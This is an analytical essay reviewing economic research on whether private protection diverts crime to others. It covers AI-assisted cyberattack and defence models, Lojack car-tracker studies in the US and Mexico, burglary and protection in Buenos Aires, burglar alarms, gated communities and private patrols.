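Bono examines what happens when attackers and defenders can both use AI. The formal part of the paper has one attacker and one defender. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also weakens the defender's AI, for example by learning to evade a detector. The more AI the defender has deployed, the more there is for the attacker to weaken, so each side's investment can encourage the other's.

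A defender's position also depends on whether a warning in one place helps in another. A company might have ten separate systems an attacker could enter, such as email, cloud storage and payroll. Let *N* be the number of systems, and let γ measure how much a signal from one helps detection on the others, from 0 for no help to 1 for full help. If the company has a fixed capacity for examining signals and has to divide it among the systems, the attacker's advantage at the start of the race is proportional to

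*N*/(1 + γ(*N* − 1)).

With ten systems and no linking of signals, this equals 10. With γ at 0.1 it falls to 5.3, and with full linking it is 1, as if the company had only one system to defend. Even a little linking therefore helps a lot. Better detectors and more computing power also help the defender, but they don't remove the disadvantage of having more systems to watch.

Bono extends this reasoning to many organisations, where an attack on one can warn the others. Each organisation pays the full cost of contributing its signals but gets only part of the benefit, so it shares too little. Each also spends too much on its own defences, because some of the benefit comes from sending attackers elsewhere. If that is right, moving some of the money from private defences to shared detection would make the organisations safer overall.

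Bono argues for this conclusion but acknowledges that the paper does not derive it. The formal result concerns signals within one organisation, and there is no solved model of many defenders choosing how much to share. The claim about sharing seems plausible to me as ordinary public-good reasoning, though leaks and free-riding could make a real pool less useful. The claim that private defence is a zero-sum contest is weaker, because it requires every averted attack to reappear elsewhere. In the example of the 100 firms, if 30 have protection and *r* is 0.18, they avert six attacks and only about one reappears, so their spending would not be zero-sum, though it could still be too high.

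Sharing signals would not necessarily help outsiders either. If only members can use the pooled signals, and attackers learn who the members are, better detection inside the pool can divert attacks to outsiders, just as a stronger lock does. Opening the pool to more organisations reduces this problem and brings in more signals, an advantage that window bars don't have.

### Protection that advertises something valuable

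All the visible protections discussed so far make a target less attractive, but a camera outside a house may suggest there is something worth stealing inside. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (Baumann and Friehe, 2012) studies thieves who can see whether a house is protected but not what it contains. Owners of valuable property have more to gain from protection, so more of them buy it, and the thieves know this.

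Protection repels attackers if they expect to take less from protected firms than from unprotected ones, and attracts them if they expect to take more. Suppose unprotected firms hold data worth $50,000 on average and an attacker can expect to get 60% of it, or $30,000. Protected firms hold data worth $400,000 on average, and their protection cuts the attacker's expected share to 10%, or $40,000, so attackers concentrate on them. If protection cut the share to 5%, or $20,000, attackers would prefer the unprotected firms. In this example, protection attracts attackers unless it keeps their share below 7.5%.

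Baumann and Friehe find that too few people buy protection when the attraction is stronger than the diversion. Attackers crowd around the protected group, so each new member makes the others safer by spreading the attackers over more targets. People don't count that benefit to others when deciding whether to join. This reverses the complaint about club goods, since existing members would gain from letting more people in and outsiders would face less risk than one might expect from the members' protection.

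I doubt that this happens often with ordinary burglary, but the evidence is ambiguous. Baumann and Friehe cite US figures in which households earning $15,000 to $25,000 a year suffered 32.8 burglaries per thousand, against 16.7 for households earning $75,000 or more. Thieves could have been avoiding the richer, better-protected homes, or they could have tried those homes more often and failed more often. To tell which, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successful burglaries.

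How an AI protection affects other targets depends a lot on what membership reveals. Attackers learn nothing about someone from a spam filter that comes with every email account, but a published list of members of a small programme for operators of critical infrastructure would show them which organisations somebody considered important enough to protect first. Strong protection could still make these organisations poor targets for ordinary criminals, but an attacker with more time and money might use the list to find valuable systems.

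### An attacker who wants one particular target

Diversion also fails when the attacker has no interest in a substitute. A spy who wants the plans for a particular aircraft won't switch to an unrelated company just because its passwords are weaker. Acemoglu and his co-authors briefly consider attackers who choose targets by their position or other characteristics, regardless of how well protected they are. Spending more doesn't deter such an attacker, so targets no longer compete to be less attractive than their neighbours. Their spending decisions then resemble those under a random attack, where the main externality is the benefit of stopping contagion.

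In the outsider formula, *r* is then zero, and the furniture shop's risk stays the same however well the aircraft maker protects itself. The same is true of the states in Bono's paper that respond to better detection by changing their method but not their target. Protection still helps the target because the simpler attacks these states switch to are less potent, but the attacks may not stop.

Firms connected to the target are an important exception. If the aircraft maker's network becomes too hard to enter, the spy may try a small company that makes its bolts or maintains its software. That supplier now faces more attacks because its customer is better protected, even though the spy's goal has not changed. The supplier's risk can't be estimated from randomly chosen outsiders like the furniture shop, and the average displacement rate across all firms could be close to zero while the supplier's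 risk rises sharply. The aircraft maker has a selfish reason to help, since a break-in at the supplier may lead to its own plans.

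## Visible and hidden protection

Lojack, a device for tracking stolen cars, has provided something close to a real-world test of Shavell's distinction between protection that thieves can see and protection that they can't. It went on sale in the United States in a form that thieves could not detect. In Mexico, Ford later installed it in certain models and advertised which ones.

A Lojack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, which the installer hides in one of many possible places in the car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that 95% of stolen cars with Lojack were returned to their owners, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without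 it. But a Lojack doesn't make the car harder to steal, and a thief can't see it from the outside and so doesn't know to choose a different car.

### Hidden trackers in American cities

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how car theft changed when the device arrived in a city. Their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. The company needed the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt could therefore compare changes in theft between cities with and without the device.

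Comparing theft levels between cities would have been misleading. According to *Lojack*, a set of course slides on the study, the cities with the system averaged 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, against 12 in the whole sample. Ayres and Levitt also collected data on each city's economy, police and age mix, because crime was changing quickly in those years for other reasons.

They found that every three Lojacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Thefts also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, which counts against the idea that thieves had simply moved to the suburbs. Rates of other crimes hardly changed. After Lojack arrived, car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles, although these raw figures include the effects of anything else happening in those cities.

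Five years after Lojack entered a market, only about 2% of cars there had one. Even this small share could matter because professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have a Lojack, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year for parts has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with the device (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). With 100 cars, the chance is 95%. A single tracked car can lead the police to the whole business, and police in Los Angeles used Lojack to break up 53 such workshops.

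Most of the benefit of Lojack went to people who had not bought it. If a device prevents one theft every three years, and a theft costs the victim $4,000, the device is worth about $1,300 a year to other car owners. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, report almost the same figure from Ayres and Levitt's work. Buyers paid $695 and got less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, one more device could bring society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, yet few people bought one.

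Insurers might have solved this by offering discounts, since they pay for most thefts. But an insurer with a tenth of the market gets only about a tenth of the savings when one of its customers installs a Lojack, and its competitors get the rest. Cook and MacDonald found that only nine states required insurers to give discounts for anti-theft devices. Ayres and Levitt judged that the existing discounts were well below what would be best for society.

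### Advertised trackers in Mexico

Ford's Mexican programme began in 2001 with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco. By 2003 it covered nine models in four states, which included the country's two largest metropolitan areas. Ford installed Lojack free in new cars and paid for the first year of service. The cars had no stickers, but local dealers ran campaigns publicising the models that came with it. A thief who recognised a car's model and age therefore knew whether it was likely to have Lojack.

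Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect using Mexican insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004. Each report gave the car's model, the year of its sale, and the date and state of the theft. Insurers had little reason to distort these records, and they kept a report on file even if the police found the car. A fall in reported thefts therefore means that thieves took fewer cars, not that owners recovered more of them.

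The records left out uninsured cars, which would be a problem if Lojack had led owners to drop their insurance. Gonzalez-Navarro found no significant change in coverage, but the margin of error was wide. I find it more reassuring that about 70% of new cars were bought on credit, because lenders required insurance.

Thefts of the Lojack models fell by 48% in the four programme states and rose by 52% in the others. An analyst who used the other states as an ordinary comparison group, assuming they showed what would have happened without the programme, would have overstated its effect as a 66% reduction (1 − 0.52/1.52). The displaced thefts would have inflated the estimate, and the analyst would have missed the harm to owners in the other states.

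Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group of cars with its own past, a method called interrupted time series. In simplified form, his model is

expected thefts = cars sold × exp(*a* + *b* + *c* + β),

where *a* is the usual risk for that model in that state, *b* is the state's trend over time, *c* is the effect of the car's age, and β is the change when Lojack arrives. For equipped cars β was −0.66, which multiplies thefts by 0.52. For the same models in other states it was 0.42, which multiplies them by 1.52.

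With this method, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of Lojack, but theft risk for these models had been flat before the programme. Gonzalez-Navarro also used states more than about 930 kilometres away as an unaffected comparison group, which let him account for national trends in each model. With this comparison, the estimated fall for equipped cars was 43%, and the estimated rise in the other states did not change.

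His main estimates, in insured thefts per year, were:

| Cars | Thefts before the programme | Change | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lojack models, programme states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Lojack models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, programme states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If an estimated change is less than about twice its standard error, the true change could easily be zero.

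### How much of the theft moved

Dividing 22 by 119 gives a displacement rate of 18%. On these figures, most of the reduction was real, since 97 of the 119 thefts did not reappear among the same models elsewhere. The effect on outsiders was still large because the other states had few of these cars. Those cars' risk of theft rose by half on average, and by 156% in the closest third of states, within 320 kilometres of the programme.

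The thefts that did move followed demand for particular models. Someone who needs a door for a Windstar can't use one from a Volkswagen, but if Windstars become too risky to steal in Jalisco, a parts dealer can get them from the next state. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, even ones of the same type, such as other minivans. Cook and MacDonald cite a US government analysis of another visible protection, identification numbers stamped on car parts, in which thefts shifted from new, marked cars to older, unmarked ones.

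The evidence on other models is weak, though. If all 97 remaining thefts had moved to other models in the programme states, thefts of those models would have risen by only 2.5%, far too little to detect in the data. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), found instead that nearly all the prevented thefts reappeared in nearby states, mostly as thefts of other models.

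The choice of trend seems to explain much of the difference. The 2008 version assumed that theft in each state followed a straight-line trend, while the main estimates in 2013 allowed the trend to curve. The 2013 paper also reports straight-line results, in which thefts of other models outside the programme rise by about 12%, or 96 a year. Together with the shift among Lojack models, that rise would cancel the whole reduction. However, the 12% is only marginally significant, and the sum leaves out the possible fall in thefts of other models inside the programme states. I would treat 18% as a fairly solid estimate for close substitutes but a shaky one for car theft as a whole.

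Thieves may also have turned to other crimes. Convictions for theft of all kinds rose by about 10% in the programme states, but with only 28 observations this could be chance. The police may also have been catching more car thieves.

### Why a few hidden trackers did so much

Equipped cars in Mexico suffered about five insured thefts per 1,000 a year after their risk had roughly halved, so the programme prevented about one insured theft a year for every 150 to 200 cars fitted. Counting uninsured cars might double the effect, but it would still be far below the one theft prevented for every three devices in American cities. The two countries differ in many ways besides the visibility of the trackers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility. Still, Ford put a tracker in every new car of the chosen models, and most of those trackers may have added little protection.

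The programme's second year supports this. Owners then had to pay about $100 to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second, so owners who had stopped paying seem to have kept most of the protection. Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, but Ayres and Levitt also found that each additional device did much less to reduce theft once a few percent of cars had one.

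Hidden protection works at such low coverage only if a criminal who runs into it loses a great deal. In the 2008 version of the Mexican study, a thief weighs the payment for a car against the chance of failure and the harm of going to jail. Suppose a workshop pays $1,000 for a car, stealing it takes $400 worth of effort, and thieves get caught only when the car has a Lojack. If 3% of cars have one, the expected payment is $970, so a thief who loses nothing but the car when caught will carry on. If an arrest is as bad as losing $20,000, the expected penalty is $600. That leaves $370, which is less than the $400 of effort, so the thief stops.

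A criminal whose cyberattack fails often risks very little. A hidden AI system that blocks one attempt in thirty may delay an attacker on another continent by only a few minutes. It will deter attacks in general only if it does more, such as leading to arrests, freezing the stolen money, or exposing an attack method that other firms can then block.

### What attackers can see of an AI protection

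A published list of partners in a restricted programme is the closest AI equivalent of Ford's advertising. Attackers can expect members to have fewer flaws, though they can't see which ones have been repaired, and can infer that organisations not on the list probably lack the tool. A security badge on a website resembles a burglar alarm sign, which Collett-Schmitt, in *Alarming Behavior*, treats as both deterring burglars and sending them to homes without alarms. If attackers believe a badge, it can divert them even when the site has little protection.

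Silent monitoring is harder to avoid. Suppose a bank uses AI to check a random tenth of its accounts for signs of fraud each day, without telling anyone which ones. Criminals can't target only the unchecked accounts, so the customers who hold them also benefit from any deterrence. But criminals may know that this bank runs such checks and a smaller one does not. The checks could then help all of the bank's customers while diverting fraud to the smaller bank. Lojack in Mexico worked similarly in its second year, when thieves could tell which models had it but not which individual cars.

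Sellers have a commercial reason to make protection visible, because the buyer then keeps more of the benefit. Gonzalez-Navarro compares the two ways of selling Lojack. The Mexican approach put more devices on the road but harmed outsiders, while the American approach helped outsiders but sold too few devices. I expect the market for AI security to favor visible protection too, with too many badges and not enough of the quiet monitoring that helps catch attackers.

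### Could cheap probing expose hidden protection?

A car thief could find out whether a car had a Lojack only by stealing it and risking arrest. A hacker can often test a system from a distance, and AI makes this faster. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using AI agents for "machine-speed intrusions". In one AI-run intrusion covered in Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, the attackers sent 56 requests to a cloud service in 141 milliseconds. If a failed attempt takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk, attackers can try a known flaw on thousands of firms and find out which ones have repaired it, even when the repair can't otherwise be seen from outside.

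Murphy and Stone's account suggests that this would divert attacks only while skilled attackers are scarce, though that is an inference. Suppose a gang scans 1,000 firms and finds that 100 have a certain flaw. Forty of them use a restricted AI tool to repair it. If the gang has only enough skilled people to rob 20 firms a month, it still robs 20, and the monthly risk to each of the other 60 rises from 20% to 33%. If AI lets the gang rob every firm it can enter, the number of victims falls from 100 to 60, and the firms that still have the flaw are no worse off.

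Blocked attackers sometimes try the same target again rather than moving to another. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (Symantec, 2026) describes one such case. Security software blocked the attackers' first attempts, which they had typed by hand. The next day they returned with commands that appeared to be AI-generated and made rapid progress. They had already got into one of the retailer's servers, which may have made trying again easier than starting on a new target.

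Probing also gives defenders information. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports very rapid growth in successful attacks by AI agents, but it also calls these attacks "noisy" and describes ways to detect them. If firms pool what they detect, as Bono recommends, a probe of one firm can warn others. A defender can also watch an intruder for a while before reacting, to avoid revealing that it has detected the intrusion, although the intruder may do damage in the meantime.

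Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model, where the attacker studies the defender's design before acting. Hidden protection can still work under this assumption. American car thieves could know exactly how Lojack worked without knowing which cars had it. An AI monitor could keep the same advantage if its operator chose at random which accounts to check and changed the selection often enough that what attackers learned from earlier probes was soon out of date.

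## Burglary, private guards and gated neighbourhoods

The studies of car trackers don't show whether the victims of displaced thefts were richer or poorer than the people with trackers. *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2006) examines that question for homes in Buenos Aires between 1990 and 2001, when crime rose sharply and many better-off households hired guards or installed alarms.

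### Rich and poor homes in Buenos Aires

In 2002 a polling company interviewed 500 households for the study. It reached 200 in the city and 200 in the suburbs by telephone, and held street interviews with 100 people who had no landline. The survey asked whether anyone had forced their way into the home, or robbed a member of the household elsewhere, in each of three periods. People often refuse to reveal their income, especially in a survey about security, so the researchers ranked households by education, occupation, cars and appliances. They called the upper half rich and the lower half poor.

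| Share of households | 1990–94 | 1995–2000 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home robbery, rich | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Home robbery, poor | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Street robbery, rich | 12% | 33% | 38% |
| Street robbery, poor | 8% | 22% | 31% |
| Private guards, rich | 7% | 22% | 23% |
| Private guards, poor | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Alarm, rich | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Alarm, poor | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The 7-point rise in home robbery among the poor is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small fall among the rich could easily be. The gap between the two changes is about 9 points, with a standard error of 4, so the true gap could be as small as a point or two.

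Street robbery serves as a comparison because the rich had little protection on the street that the poor lacked. Few people in Argentina had bodyguards, and by 2001 about 60% of each group said they avoided dark places. Street robbery rose by similar amounts in both groups, as one would expect if the difference in burglary came from guards and alarms that only the rich could afford. Both groups also reported similar police patrols on their streets, which counts against the idea that the police had neglected poor districts.

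Di Tella and his co-authors explain the pattern with a simple model. In it, people whose wages would fall below a certain level turn to crime, and everyone else decides whether to buy protection that always works and is visible to robbers. Robbers can't see how much a household owns, so they choose at random among the unprotected.

Suppose 50 households own $10,000 each and 50 own $2,000 each, a robber takes everything, and protection costs $1,000 a year. With eight robbers, each robbing one home a year, every household has an 8% risk. A rich household expects to lose $800, so it doesn't buy protection. If a recession raises the number of robbers to 12, that expected loss becomes $1,200 and all the rich households buy protection. The 12 robbers then have only 50 homes to choose from, so each poor household's risk is 24%, instead of the 12% it would be if nobody bought protection. The poor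 households still don't buy any, because they expect to lose only $480.

The number of robbers in this model depends on wages, not on how many homes have protection, so the model assumes that every averted robbery moves to another home. It shows how this diversion could burden the poor, but whether it did has to be tested against the data.

### How much of the rise was diversion?

Di Tella and colleagues first estimated how well protection worked by tracking changes within households. They scored each home 0 if it had neither guards nor an alarm, 0.5 if it had one and 1 if it had both. A rise from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of 18.3 percentage points in the chance of a robbery. For a household whose protection didn't change, the chance rose by 4 percentage points between the first and last periods. The researchers then calculated how much each group's own protection should have offset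 that rise.

| | Rich | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected rise without more protection | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Increase in protection score | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Reduction from own protection (score × 18.3) | 2.8 points | 1.1 points, rounded down |
| Predicted rise | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Observed change | No significant change | 7 points |

The robbery rate among the poor rose by about 4 percentage points more than this calculation predicts. The researchers conjecture that the excess consists of robberies diverted from the rich, and a statistical test could not rule out that every robbery the rich avoided was shifted to the poor. The test was not very demanding, however, because each half of the sample had about 250 households, so a 7-point rise means fewer than 20 additional victims.

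The calculation also assumes that robbery would have risen equally for rich and poor if neither had bought protection. The 4-point figure is roughly an average over the two groups, so if robbery grew faster among the poor for any reason, the method would show an unexplained excess for them and a shortfall for the rich.

Ronconi (2010) suggests such a reason in *Comment on "Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave"*. The burglars of 2001 may have been different sorts of people from those of 1990. Argentina was in a deep economic crisis, and a cheap, highly addictive cocaine residue called paco had reached the shantytowns. New offenders might have stolen from their neighbours, most of whom were poor. Robbery of poor homes would then have risen even if no rich household had bought an alarm. The survey has no data on offenders, so it can't separate this explanation from diversion.

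Ronconi also asks why a burglar put off by one rich home would go to a poor one. Only a quarter of rich homes had alarms in 2001, and a similar share had guards. Even if no home had both, more than half had neither. The model avoids this problem by assuming that burglars can't tell rich homes from poor ones, which Ronconi considers unrealistic.

Guards may be part of the answer, since a guard in a street booth can watch several houses. In a further test, Di Tella and his co-authors found that a rich household tended to suffer fewer robberies when the rich households in its zone had more protection, even after allowing for the household's own protection. The result was only marginally significant. If it is right, protection helped some neighbours, and unprotected rich homes were harder to rob than they look in the survey.

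The first period covers five years and the last covers one, which affects the arithmetic more directly. Di Tella and his co-authors argue that this affects rich and poor alike, which is roughly true of the ratio between the groups but not of the difference in percentage points. If the risk was the same each year, rich households' 11% risk over the first period was about 2.3% a year. Their annual risk therefore rose about fourfold, to 9%, so the crime wave affected them too. For the poor, it rose from about 1% to 12%. The poor's annual risk rose by about 4 points more than that of the rich, compared with 9 points in the unadjusted figures.

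Risk still shifts towards the poor after this correction. Rich homes went from about twice the risk of poor homes to three quarters of it. But the predicted 2.9-point rise compares a five-year risk with a one-year risk, so we can't work out how many robberies moved from how far the actual rise exceeded the prediction.

Some of the apparent increase probably comes from people forgetting older crimes. Those interviewed in 2002 were recalling events up to 12 years old, and recorded crime in the city roughly tripled, far less than a twelvefold rise. The survey asked only about serious crimes, which people remember better, and repeated one question about the early 1990s at the end of the interview. The two sets of answers agreed closely, and the differences were unrelated to income. This shows that people answered consistently within an interview, which is a weaker test than checking their memories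 against records. Ronconi adds that the study classified households by their position in 2002, so some of the "rich" may have been poor in 1990.

Burglary in Buenos Aires probably became more concentrated on poorer homes as richer ones bought protection. Di Tella and his co-authors cite work by Steven Levitt that found a similar shift in the United States, where low-income households were slightly less likely than high-income ones to be burgled in the 1970s but 60% more likely by the 1990s. Whether protection caused the shift in Argentina is much less certain, and their study doesn't provide a usable displacement rate.

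### Burglar alarms

An alarm with a sign outside visibly protects a single house, so any diversion of burglars to other houses should be easy to detect. Collett-Schmitt reviews research with burglars, which suggests that they prefer to avoid houses with alarms. One retired professional said he switched to homes that had neither an alarm nor a large dog. In the Philadelphia suburbs, among households that took at least three smaller precautions, those without an alarm were about five times as likely to be burgled as those with one. None of this shows whether burglars who avoided an alarm found another victim.

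Collett-Schmitt tried to measure the combined effect of deterrence and diversion across 219 American counties. The study had no counts of alarms, so it estimated them from security companies' sales. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of homes with an alarm was associated with a fall in burglary of about half a percent, which could well have been due to chance. The result could mean that diversion cancelled most of the benefit, or that alarms did little.

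Collett-Schmitt then used the prices and market shares of home insurers in Illinois to estimate diversion separately. An insurer gains when a customer's alarm keeps burglars out, but loses when they rob another of its customers instead. In the first results, alarms raised the risk to homes without them by about 10% on average. However, the model implied that almost every home had an alarm and that some groups of homes faced a yearly burglary risk above 50%, when actual rates in the United States were a few percent at most. When Collett-Schmitt set the share of homes with alarms to a more realistic 15%, alarms appeared to make other homes 12% to 16% safer. These estimates are weak evidence in either direction because their sign depends on the assumed share of homes with alarms.

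Lee and Wilson (2012), in *Spatial impact of burglar alarms on the decline of residential burglary*, used police records and alarm permits to map burglaries and alarms in Newark, New Jersey. Alarms were clustered, and the clusters lay apart from the places with the most burglaries. Lee and Wilson took this as evidence of diffusion of benefits, in which protection also makes nearby places safer. But diversion would produce the same map if burglars left the streets with alarms and worked elsewhere. The map would also look the same if people in quieter, wealthier streets were more likely to buy alarms.

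Rutgers University, where Lee did the original research, also noted that burglary in Newark fell steadily between 2001 and 2005 while the number of registered alarms rose, but many other things could have reduced burglary in those years. Security Sales & Integration's *Study Links Burglary Reduction to Increase in Alarms Systems* (2009) reports that a foundation linked to the alarm industry paid for the work, which is another reason to want stronger evidence.

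Lee and McCrie (2024), in *The Bounty of Buffers*, used a better design, with a target zone around the alarms, a buffer zone around that, and a control zone further out. They found a sizeable fall in burglary, no sign that it had moved to nearby houses, and some benefit to those houses. Their approach draws on a measure called the weighted displacement quotient. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the number of burglaries in the target, buffer and control zones, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The quotient is

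(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

Dividing by burglary in the control zone removes changes that affect the whole city. If burglary falls in the target zone, a negative quotient indicates displacement to the buffer and a positive one indicates that the buffer benefited too.

Suppose alarms cut burglaries in the target zone from 100 to 60, and ten of the 40 averted burglaries move to the buffer, raising its total from 100 to 110. The control zone stays at 1,000. The quotient is 0.01/−0.04, or −0.25, which correctly shows that a quarter of the averted burglaries moved. But if those ten move to the control zone instead, its total rises to 1,010 and the quotient is about +0.02, which hides the displacement and suggests a slight benefit to the buffer. A finding of no displacement to nearby houses is therefore weak evidence about displacement to houses across town.

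### Gated communities

A gated community is a group of homes enclosed by a wall or fence, with controlled entry. Residents share the cost of the gate and often of guards, which makes the community close to a textbook example of a club.

In *Gated communities and crime in the United States*, Branic and Kubrin (2018) compared 13,564 city blocks in Orange County, California. Estate agents' listings showed that 844 of them had at least one home in a gated community. These gated blocks had about 3.3 property crimes per 100 residents, against 6 in the others. After adjusting for income, ethnicity, length of residence and similar features of the block and its surroundings, they found 17% less property crime and 23% less violent crime in gated blocks. These adjustments nearly halved the original gap in violent crime, so much of that gap came from who lived there.

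Some of the remaining difference may have the same cause. The study covers one short period, so it can't show whether crime fell when a gate went up. It also doesn't test whether blocks just outside the gates became more dangerous, which would make the gated blocks look safer by comparison.

National figures show a similar pattern. Addington and Rennison used the US government's crime victimisation survey for 2009 and 2010. Reason's *Peaceful Lockout* quotes their finding that homes in gated communities had 33% lower odds of burglary than similar homes elsewhere. The absolute difference is small because only about 1% of gated residents were burgled.

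In South Africa, by contrast, studies have linked gated communities to higher burglary rates. *Is it safer behind the gates?* (Breetzke, Landman and Cohn, 2014) mapped 57,276 burglaries in the city of Tshwane between 2004 and 2006, along with 88 gated communities. It used a location quotient, which is the burglary rate in a place divided by the rate for the whole city. An area with 2% of the city's homes and 3% of its burglaries would have a quotient of 1.5. The study calculated this quotient for the communities and for rings around them, at distances such as 150 and 300 metres. Burglary rates were above the city average both inside the gates and just outside them. A separate analysis, *Burglary in Gated Communities* (Breetzke and Cohn, 2013), found that gated neighbourhoods had higher rates by day and by night.

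High burglary rates just outside a wall could result from diversion, but they could also reflect high rates across a whole wealthy district. Most of Tshwane's gated communities are in the formerly whites-only south-east of the city, close to national roads. Burglars may have gone there because the homes had more to steal and the roads made escape quick. A gate can also signal that there is something worth stealing, as Baumann and Friehe's model predicts for visible protection in general. Residents may also have built gates because burglary was already a problem. To separate these explanations, researchers would need burglary rates for both sides of the wall from before it was built.

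The barriers around gated communities also vary a lot. The communities in Tshwane had three entrances on average, but one had 17. Breetzke and colleagues found that some physical features were associated with much less burglary, so an average over all 88 communities could hide the difference between effective and useless barriers.

Few studies have followed neighbourhoods over time. One from 1986, cited by Breetzke and colleagues, found that burglary dropped in the first year after a neighbourhood became gated but soon returned to the level outside the gates. They also cite an analysis by Helsley and Strange in which gates always divert crime to other communities. In that analysis, gates usually reduce total crime too, except when gating damages legitimate employment, because people who lose honest work may turn to crime.

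### Patrols that somebody other than the city pays for

Unlike an alarm or a gate, a patrol can protect people who don't pay for it. Property owners in a business improvement district agree to pay an extra tax for local services, which usually include guards. Fabbri and Klick (2021), in *The Ineffectiveness of 'Observe and Report' Patrols on Crime*, note that studies of these districts, including one by Cook and MacDonald, have generally found that crime falls. But the districts also spend money on cleaning and cameras, so it is hard to tell how much the guards contribute. Where owners can agree on a new tax, people may also have already started looking after the area better.

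The University of Pennsylvania provides a cleaner test because it pays for extra police in part of Philadelphia, and their patrols stop at a fixed boundary. MacDonald, Klick and Grunwald (2012) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing blocks on either side of the boundary, which should be similar except for the patrols. They estimated that the extra police reduced crime by 45% to 60%. The published version, *The Effect of Private Police on Crime*, put the reduction at 43% to 73%.

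These are large effects, but diversion could inflate them, as it did in the simple comparison between Mexican states. Suppose each side of the boundary would have ten crimes a month without patrols. Patrols reduce crime on their side to six, but two of the other four crimes move across the street, raising the total there to 12. Comparing the two sides would suggest that patrols halved crime, when they reduced it by 40% on the patrolled side and by only 10% across both sides. If criminals instead avoided the whole neighbourhood, crime would fall on both sides and the comparison would understate the benefit.

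In *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement*, Heaton, Hunt and colleagues studied the University of Chicago's police and found no short-term change in crime after the university extended its patrol area. But when they compared the two sides of the patrol boundary, they found much less crime, especially violent crime, on the patrolled side. They attribute the difference between these results to a delay before patrols take effect. If that's right, an evaluation that ends after a few months could miss most of the benefit, and perhaps most of any displacement too.

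In Oakland, California, the effect came quickly and then disappeared. After an armed robbery at a carpool stop in 2013, residents of Lower Rockridge raised money online for private patrols. One or two uniformed, unarmed guards covered the area for 35 to 45 hours a week and called the police if they saw anything suspicious. They patrolled every street equally, whether or not its residents had contributed.

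Fabbri and Klick examined monthly police data from 2007 to 2016. Crime in the patrolled area, Lower Rockridge, fell from an average of 100 incidents a month before the patrols to 66 afterwards, but the average in Oakland's other police beats fell by more than half, from 51 to 24. Because those beats were so different from Lower Rockridge, Fabbri and Klick compared it with a weighted mixture of them, chosen so that crime had followed the same path in both before the patrols began. Relative to this mixture, crime in Lower Rockridge fell at first, but the difference was only marginally significant and disappeared within six months.

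The residents' organisation cites a more favourable analysis, in which burglary and robbery fell by almost a quarter. Fabbri and Klick say that result comes from using the rest of the city as the comparison. They suggest that criminals were wary of the guards at first, then learned that the guards could only call the police, which any resident could already do. The Pennsylvania officers, by contrast, carry guns and can make arrests.

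If criminals stopped avoiding the guards within six months, any diversion to other neighbourhoods would have been just as brief. Fabbri and Klick did not measure whether crime moved to other parts of Oakland in the first few months.

### Why the results differ

Offenders differ in how far they will travel. Collett-Schmitt cites research by Bowers and Johnson in which burglars sought out unprotected homes near protected ones, as well as areas that resembled the ones they had left. A burglar on foot who knows only a few streets may have no good targets elsewhere, while a professional thief with a car and a buyer can work in the next city. In Mexico, thefts of cars with Lojack moved to other states, so a study of the surrounding streets would have missed them. If Ronconi is right that many of the new burglars in Buenos Aires stole from their neighbours, those burglars were among the least mobile,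 and alarms in distant rich districts would hardly have affected them.

Displacement also depends on the size of the protected area. Burglars deterred by one house's alarm can easily turn to the house next door, on a street they already know. If the whole neighbourhood is protected, they have to find a new place to work, and some will give up. Area-wide protection may therefore have a lower displacement rate, but it can still be worse for the people at its edge.

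Suppose protection averts two burglaries a year for every 100 homes that have it, and half of those move to adjacent homes. If the 100 homes are scattered through a suburb and each has eight unprotected neighbours, the extra burglary is spread over 800 homes and raises each one's risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If the 100 homes form a square inside a wall, only 44 homes surround it, and each one's risk rises by 2.3 points. Even if the wall meant that only a tenth of the averted burglaries moved, the risk would rise by almost half a point, several times the increase for the scattered homes' neighbours. Averaging over the whole suburb would show little harm in either case.

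The studies also cover different areas. The Buenos Aires study covered an entire metropolitan area but couldn't trace where any robbery had moved from. Lee and McCrie looked at nearby houses, where displacement is easiest to detect and where a patrol car or a watchful neighbour is most likely to help everyone. The university studies used the nearest unpatrolled blocks, where displaced crime might first appear, as their comparison group.

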